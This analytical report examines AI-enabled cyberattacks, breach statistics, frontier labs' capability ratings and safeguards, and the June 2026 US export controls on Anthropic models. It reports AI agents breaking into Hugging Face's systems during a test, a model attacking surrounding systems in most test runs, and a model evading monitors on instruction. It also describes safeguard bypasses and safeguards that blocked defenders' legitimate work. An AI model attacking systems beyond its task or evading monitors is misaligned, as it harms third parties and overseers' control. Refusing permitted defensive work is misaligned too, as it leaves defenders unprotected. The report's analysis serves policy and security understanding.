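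Microsoft's assessment seems to have changed during the year. In April, its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks, but that attackers' objectives had not changed and a person was typically still involved. Six months later, in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI was letting attackers operate with greater "speed, scale, and autonomy". The articles about that report emphasised its more dramatic findings. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, focused on how quickly attackers act once inside a network, and Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, highlighted automated ransomware attacks.

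The two Microsoft publications can't be cleanly compared as before and after, because the annual report covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to that report, attackers heavily exploit people to gain access, through phishing and impersonation, and strong login protection is one of the best safeguards. The recommendations would have been familiar before coding assistants existed.

All four companies sell AI, and Google and Microsoft also sell protection against attacks. An AI provider has reasons both to advertise its vigilance and to play down how much its product helped attackers. The companies' broad agreement that ordinary misuse has mainly involved using AI to do familiar work faster therefore carries some weight. They differ more about how far autonomous attacks have spread, which is also harder to judge from one company's records.

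### Counting attacks and counting detections

A model could get much better at hacking without any change in how many organisations suffer attacks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that announcements about models such as Mythos Preview have fuelled speculation about what comes next. Breach statistics, the obvious place to look for an effect, lag behind the models.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Its sources include forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers, so its coverage is broader than any AI provider's. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen or misused credentials in 13%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials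 did not rank first.

The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, about six months or more before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They are therefore too early to reflect the most capable AI models, although this is the effect one would expect from models that write exploits. Verizon acknowledges in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that the data predates the latest advances, but also says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

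Other data make AI look even less like the main cause. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that exploits were the most common way attackers got in during 2025, at 32%. They had been the most common for six years in a row, starting long before anyone had a coding agent. Verizon and Mandiant see different victims, which probably explains why only Verizon found a change in the most common method.

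The headline of Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* described breaches through exploited flaws as "AI-related", although Verizon had counted how attackers got in, not whether they used AI.

Slow repairs help explain why exploits work so often:

| Verizon's measure | Previous year | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
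| Median time to fix one fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Ransomware's share of breaches | 44% | 48% |
| Median ransom paid | $150,000 | $139,875 |

The flaws in the first two rows come from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, so its staff may have worked just as hard and still fallen behind. AI could have contributed by helping attackers exploit more flaws, but the table can't show whether it did.

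The ransomware figures are just as ambiguous. Ransomware was involved in a larger share of breaches, but 69% of victims did not pay and the median payment fell, so attacks may have become more common while earning less per victim. The larger share could also mean only that other kinds of breach became less common.

Verizon had never examined so many breaches, but it had also never received so many cases. The number of recorded attacks depends on two things:

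recorded attacks = actual attacks × share that somebody detects and reports

If 10,000 attacks happen every year and the share recorded rises from 20% to 30%, the recorded number rises from 2,000 to 3,000. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that attacks had increased by half. Counts of attacks that used AI also rise when investigators start looking for signs of AI.

Verizon reports more zero-days and critical vulnerabilities than the year before, whereas Sanabria had seen no increase in attackers' use of zero-days. Both can be right, because attackers may never use a newly discovered flaw. The members of Project Glasswing alone reported a far larger number of serious flaws in the spring of 2026 than in 2025, and they were trying to fix them. Counts of newly reported flaws will therefore rise as AI improves, even if attackers do nothing.

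Verizon reports that the median technique in AI-assisted malware development already appeared in 55 known examples of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. In a passage that Devdiscourse quotes, Verizon describes AI's main impact as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but it warns that this assessment might already be obsolete. These findings don't independently confirm Anthropic's study, because Anthropic supplied data on many of the same accounts.

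### The October 2026 wave

*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a single attack that began on 25 September 2026. A hacker directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites, and over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. The hacker had nothing more to do once the agents had started, and spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code.

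This is unusually informative because the failed attempts are known. The agents succeeded at about 8% of the sites, and each attempt cost roughly $4, or $50 per breach. A person who spent just one hour on each site would have needed 30 working weeks. AI seems to have affected the number of attempts more than any other term in Murray and colleagues' formula, since a success rate of 8% is not impressive in itself.

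In another case, in mid-October, an autonomous agent attacked OpenCode, an AI coding platform, continuously for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent the users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700. Forlini also reports that an agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The company's staff tried to use a closed model in their defence, but its safeguards blocked their requests, so they switched to an open-weight Chinese model.

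These incidents show that attacks with very little human involvement are now practical. They are weaker evidence that such attacks are increasing, because there are only three and journalists have become more interested in finding them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that such attacks were becoming more common, which she attributed to better coding skills and a greater ability to use other software. Her explanation fits the test results well, but it does not measure how often attacks happen.

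A better measure would keep the chance of detection constant. Researchers could put the same decoy systems online every month and record how soon somebody attacks them and how far the attacker gets. Microsoft already tracks the average time before someone attacks exposed cloud systems, a measure that does not depend on victims' reports. Such a series could show whether attacks were becoming faster or more frequent, though not, by itself, that AI was the reason.

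### Why better models might not mean more breaches

If the published statistics show less change than the tests do, timing is part of the reason. After a capable model becomes available, attackers need time to learn to use it, and victims need time to discover that they were attacked. The next edition of Verizon's report will be a fairer measure, though it will probably also miss the most recent models.

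Verizon's repair figures also support Sanabria's point that old flaws leave criminals little reason to look for new ones. Many attacks need no software flaw. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained greater privileges involved no exploit and relied instead on things such as poor settings, excessive permissions and stolen passwords. In Mandiant's 2025 data, the second most common way in was voice phishing, in which someone deceives the victim by phone, at 11% of cases. Being better at finding browser flaws doesn't make a model much more useful for voice phishing.

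The political scientist Max Smeets gives a more general reason, which is that offensive cyber operations require people, infrastructure and organisation as well as exploits. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he describes a Belarusian opposition group that wants to overthrow Alexander Lukashenko's government. The group first called itself hacktivist, a term usually associated with loosely organised activists, but Smeets considers it a digital resistance movement because it is much more centralised and has explicit goals. An exploit alone would not give loosely organised activists that structure or sense of purpose.

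Smeets's argument is strongest for operations that have to achieve something specific. A military unit that wants to disable a particular power station on a particular day needs people who understand the station, servers that are hard to trace to the unit, and a chain of command that decides when to act. It may also need to stay hidden for months. An AI model that takes over a test network in 15 hours has shown only some of the necessary abilities.

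Defenders have the same models as attackers. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, argues in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that AI now matches and sometimes exceeds human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Its examples include OpenAI's Aardvark, a security agent that found 92% of the known flaws in a set of test projects. If defenders find and fix such flaws before attackers use them, attempted attacks could increase without an increase in successful breaches. The repair times Verizon reports suggest that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them.

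### Whether cheap agents remove the obstacles

Agents can replace some of the people and organisation that Smeets considers necessary. A criminal group once needed a coordinator and specialists for research, programming and sorting stolen data. Scaffolding can now assign those tasks to copies of the same model. Attackers can also steal the infrastructure, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did when they used a victim's AI account to run attacks. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that cheap agents that never stop working fundamentally change the "economics of exploitation".

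Koch (2026) takes a middle position in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*. He expects capable people to sell what they know as packaged services, so most customers will never need to understand a new exploit. He does not expect every small criminal to become an advanced hacker. Each stage of an attack would take less time, skill, money or coordination, which he calls "attack compression", and this makes smaller companies more worthwhile to attack. The paper synthesizes other people's evidence and makes a forecast rather than measuring attacks itself, but the October attack on 1,200 websites looks very much like what he described.

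At $50 per breach, an attacker would recover the cost of the AI if about one breach in 2,800 led to the median ransom that Verizon reports. But this calculation leaves out most of the work of turning a breach into a payment. Someone must work out which stolen data are valuable, threaten the victim, negotiate, and collect the money without being caught. A lone hacker would struggle to do this well for 100 victims at once. Agents would then shift the bottleneck from breaking in to making money, though they may later help with that too.

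How much cheap agents relax Smeets's limits therefore depends on the attacker's goal. The October hacker could fail at 1,100 websites and still have 100 victims. A spy agency with the same 8% chance of breaching one particular company on that list would probably have failed. It would then need patience, inside knowledge and skilled staff, much as before. Better models should therefore affect the statistics on opportunistic crime first.

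## Company risk ratings and the June 2026 export controls

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what attackers will do with it, so they rely mostly on capability tests. In its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies for such decisions. The policies set capability thresholds, levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds new protections. In June 2026 the US government made its own judgement about two Anthropic models and used export law to restrict access to them.

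### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has two ratings for dangerous cyber capability. Under the 2025 version, a model is rated "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

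The bar for "Critical" is higher. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

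OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming model Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It based the decision on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. In a test of exploiting known browser flaws, it found and used two zero-days unknown to the testers. Astra's later results on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range were consistent with the rating.

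OpenAI can still sell a model it rates Critical, but the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating. OpenAI sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the framework did lead OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections.

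Those protections are meant to deal with malicious users and with a model that acts without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring would presumably catch some of the remaining requests. The concern about unauthorised action arose partly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cyber test. OpenAI then built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

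OpenAI also varies access by user. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

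### One Anthropic model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said they were the same underlying model at the same price. They differed in their safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted.

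Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, who had been using Mythos Preview since April. It planned to add members in consultation with the US government, and later to let other security organisations apply.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of physical equipment | Block |
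| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

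A classifier based only on the request cannot distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder, so Anthropic blocks both on Fable 5 and gives Mythos 5 to people it has vetted. When it comes to finding flaws, Anthropic is trying to withhold uplift rather than capability, so it moves a kind of flaw from high risk to low risk once other widely available models can find it, even though Fable 5 has not changed.

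Before release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every bypass was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make bypasses slow and costly enough to catch in time.

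### The export-control episode

A week before the release, a presidential executive order set out a voluntary process for powerful new models. Developers could give the government access to them up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. A Reuters report carried in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

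Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States.

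Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, although the letter did not order it to cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, describes another difficulty with such controls. A company's internal software may send requests to a controlled model automatically, so a foreign employee could use the model without logging in to it.

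On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. His second letter let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order fits an aim of controlling who uses the product better than an aim of controlling a dangerous product.

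*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to provide computing power for joint research.

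### Treating a model as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that leaves a country. US law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds in Lutnick's first letter:

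- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Rule 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, tell a company that it needs a licence. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

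BIS often sends private letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters are familiar, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

Treating an AI model as the controlled item was also new. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration abandoned before the Anthropic dispute, had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Weights resemble other controlled technology because a company can hand them over, but a customer who uses Fable 5 never receives its weights.

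The letter also treated remote access as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and only the answer reaches Canada. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers did not think BIS already had that power.

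Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and that an answer from Fable 5 reveals neither its weights nor its code. The government could respond that a rival could distill the model from its answers. But the essay points out that compiled software is exempt from the deemed-export rule, even though people can, with effort, reverse engineer it into source code. The analogy is good, but it would be weaker if copying a model from its answers proved much easier than recovering source code.

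In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. On this theory, giving a foreign user a working exploit could be an export even if logging in to Fable 5 was not. However, that would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to tell them apart from the rest. The letter named the models but did not identify any such answers.

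Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licence applications. That may be right for rule 744.22(b), but it doesn't clearly answer the members' question about the act.

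Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, says the company dropped the case after access returned. The government therefore lifted the controls without any court ruling on its legal theory. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

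### The older controls on intrusion software

Governments had already tried to control hacking software in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate export controls, added entries on "intrusion software". It defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. The definition does not require a destructive payload, which Herr and Rosenzweig consider essential to a cyberweapon.

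The controls apply to products specially designed to create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. A traveller whose laptop is infected with a virus therefore does not need an export licence.

Even so, when BIS proposed its version of the rules in 2015, security specialists objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw. The member countries added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017. The US rules took effect in 2022, with a further exception for many legitimate exports. Katie Moussouris, one of the experts who helped the US delegation renegotiate the controls, later criticised the action against Anthropic.

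An ordinary coding assistant is not specially designed to create intrusion software, so these controls probably do not cover it, even if it can create such software well. Scaffolding built to run attacks is more likely to be covered. The June letter had no design test and applied immediately to two named products, without a consultation where security specialists could point out side effects. But the United States took more than eight years to put the Wassenaar controls into effect, and a rule on AI models that took that long would describe products no longer in use.

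### How serious the bypass was

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the government's account through White House adviser David Sacks. He said that a "highly credible" partner had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks also said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", a phrase that matches neither of the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter.

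Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In one case the Amazon researchers had obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep the demonstration from anyone. Several weaker models also found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found.

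Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but outsiders supported its account. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they did not show mass exploitation of the model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved and did not think the findings were unique to Anthropic's models.

A weaker model's success at an easy task is still little evidence of what the same bypass could have unlocked on a harder one. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts this. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, researchers there agreed that both the old and the new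 safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that the demonstration was minor. The government may still have been justified in acting before it knew this. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that a cautious government stops the export first and settles the technical facts afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of a pause of a few days, about the time it takes to run the same request on other models. It does less to justify eighteen days, or to explain why those other models stayed on sale.

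The choice of target made some observers suspicious. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That history is a reason to ask for the government's evidence, but it does not prove a political motive.

A nationality rule was also a strange response to a bypass, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. The order did not target Americans, who lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

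### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Neither side had an agreed way to say how bad the bypass was. After the episode, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a severity scale. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks it works for.
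- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the bypass into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain is what an attacker gets from a bypass, and ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to get it. A bypass that takes an expert weeks of careful prompting but yields exploits that few human specialists could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease. One that works at the first attempt but returns only what a free scanner would have found would score the reverse. The easy one may look more alarming in a demonstration to officials, although the difficult one is the greater danger in the hands of a capable intelligence service.

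The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated level 0, no matter how easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

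This method would probably give the Amazon report the lowest level if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. That result would suit Anthropic, which helped write the scale after the dispute. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is still the right way to measure what it adds, but it does not measure total danger. If every company's models improve together, each new bypass could score low while attackers' existing tools make them steadily more capable.

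*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, proposes that the government do the scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported bypass, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Testing other companies' models would have independently checked Anthropic's main factual claim. CNAS's criteria are similar, but they also cover whether a bypass works only for a single exchange or for an agent's long task. This matters for coding assistants because an attacker gets far more from an agent that keeps working than from one forbidden answer.

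### Item, capability, user or conduct

Some of the rules and policies cover a particular item, and others depend on what a model can do, who is using it or what that person does.

| Rule or policy | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar controls | Item designed to create, deliver or direct intrusion software | Export licence, with exemptions for some defensive work |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Two named models and any foreign user | Licence for access |
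| Commerce letter, 26 June | User on an approved list | Mythos 5 without a licence |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | Capability in tests | Stronger safeguards and staged access |
| Fable 5's classifiers | Conduct, judged from the request | A weaker model answers |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Capability, presumed from training computation | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| US frontier bills of late 2026 | Mainly capability | Government power to block a model |
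| Computer-crime law | Conduct and intent | Prosecution |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which can include risk from offensive cyber capabilities. It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold that Gupta and Reddie criticise. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. The maker has to test the model and reduce the risk, but the Act does not ban a model for being good at hacking. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market.

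Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that the US Congress had not passed as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would provide for model evaluations and set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Because this liability depends on the model's conduct rather than the user's, it could cover a case like the Medicare breach, in which nobody intended an attack.

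Any of these bills would give the government a standing process for decisions like the one Lutnick made by private letter. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, had called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes his complaint that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

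No trigger for restrictions works well alone. A list of items quickly becomes outdated. A capability test covers abilities nobody planned, but it doesn't distinguish defenders from criminals. Checking users helps with that, but it fails if someone steals a customer's key, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. Rules about conduct put the burden on the people who cause harm, but a provider has to recognise an attack from a series of ordinary-looking requests, and prosecution usually comes after the damage is done. The companies' combination of capability ratings, user tiers and classifiers is therefore sensible in principle, but the company that sets the limits also profits from the release.

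### The cost to defenders

Lutnick's first letter took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to defend important systems. Stamos organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Some worked for companies that make or depend on AI security tools, but a break-in would also harm them.

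They worried more that companies might remove a model's ability to demonstrate exploits if having it could lead the government to shut the model down. Security teams would then lose a way to confirm which flaws are real. Moussouris argued that no fix for the reported behaviour would leave the model equally useful to defenders. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier support her argument, though they don't show how much useful work was lost.

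This is part of a broader argument that defence needs offensive agents. A company has to attack its own network to find out whether it would withstand an attack. Reading the code may reveal fifty weaknesses without showing that three minor ones, used together, give an intruder control of the whole network. Human penetration testers find such combinations, but most organisations can afford them only occasionally, while an agent could repeat the test after every significant change. If attackers have agents that can do this and defenders have only assistants that refuse to, the attackers will know more about the network than its owner does.

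Hugging Face had a version of this problem in July, when a closed model's safeguards blocked the company's staff during an attack but did not stop the intruder. As a result, the company turned to a Chinese model, over which US rules have little influence.

The argument supports access for defenders more than access for everyone. A penetration tester normally has written permission from the system's owner, and a provider could ask to see it before lifting the safeguards. This is roughly what Mythos 5 and Daybreak Blue are for. But vetting is difficult to scale. Large banks and software companies can pass it, but a town's water utility may have no security staff to apply, and volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on. A programme with about a hundred members mostly reaches organisations that were already well defended, although their repairs to common software also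 protect others.

### The case for restriction

Organisations typically take weeks to fix flaws that AI can help attackers exploit within hours. If everyone gets a much better model on the same day, attackers can use it at once, but defenders still have to test and install their fixes. Developers can narrow that gap by giving selected defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did, or by leaving dangerous functions out of the public version while defenders work on fixes.

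Anthropic accepts part of the government's case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law, but it disagreed with the evidence and the method.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This is a strong objection to controls on open-weight models, which anyone can copy and which can't be recalled once published. It fits Fable 5 poorly, because Anthropic was able to switch the model off worldwide within hours. But early restriction is also less urgent for a model on its maker's servers, because officials can still act if they discover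 a serious problem after release.

Zero-day exploits that attackers have already written with a model keep working after it is switched off, until someone finds and fixes the flaws. The case for caution before release is therefore strongest for models that can produce exploits no other model can, and weakest for abilities that many other products already offer. Anthropic says the demonstration that led to the June order showed an ability of this widely available kind.
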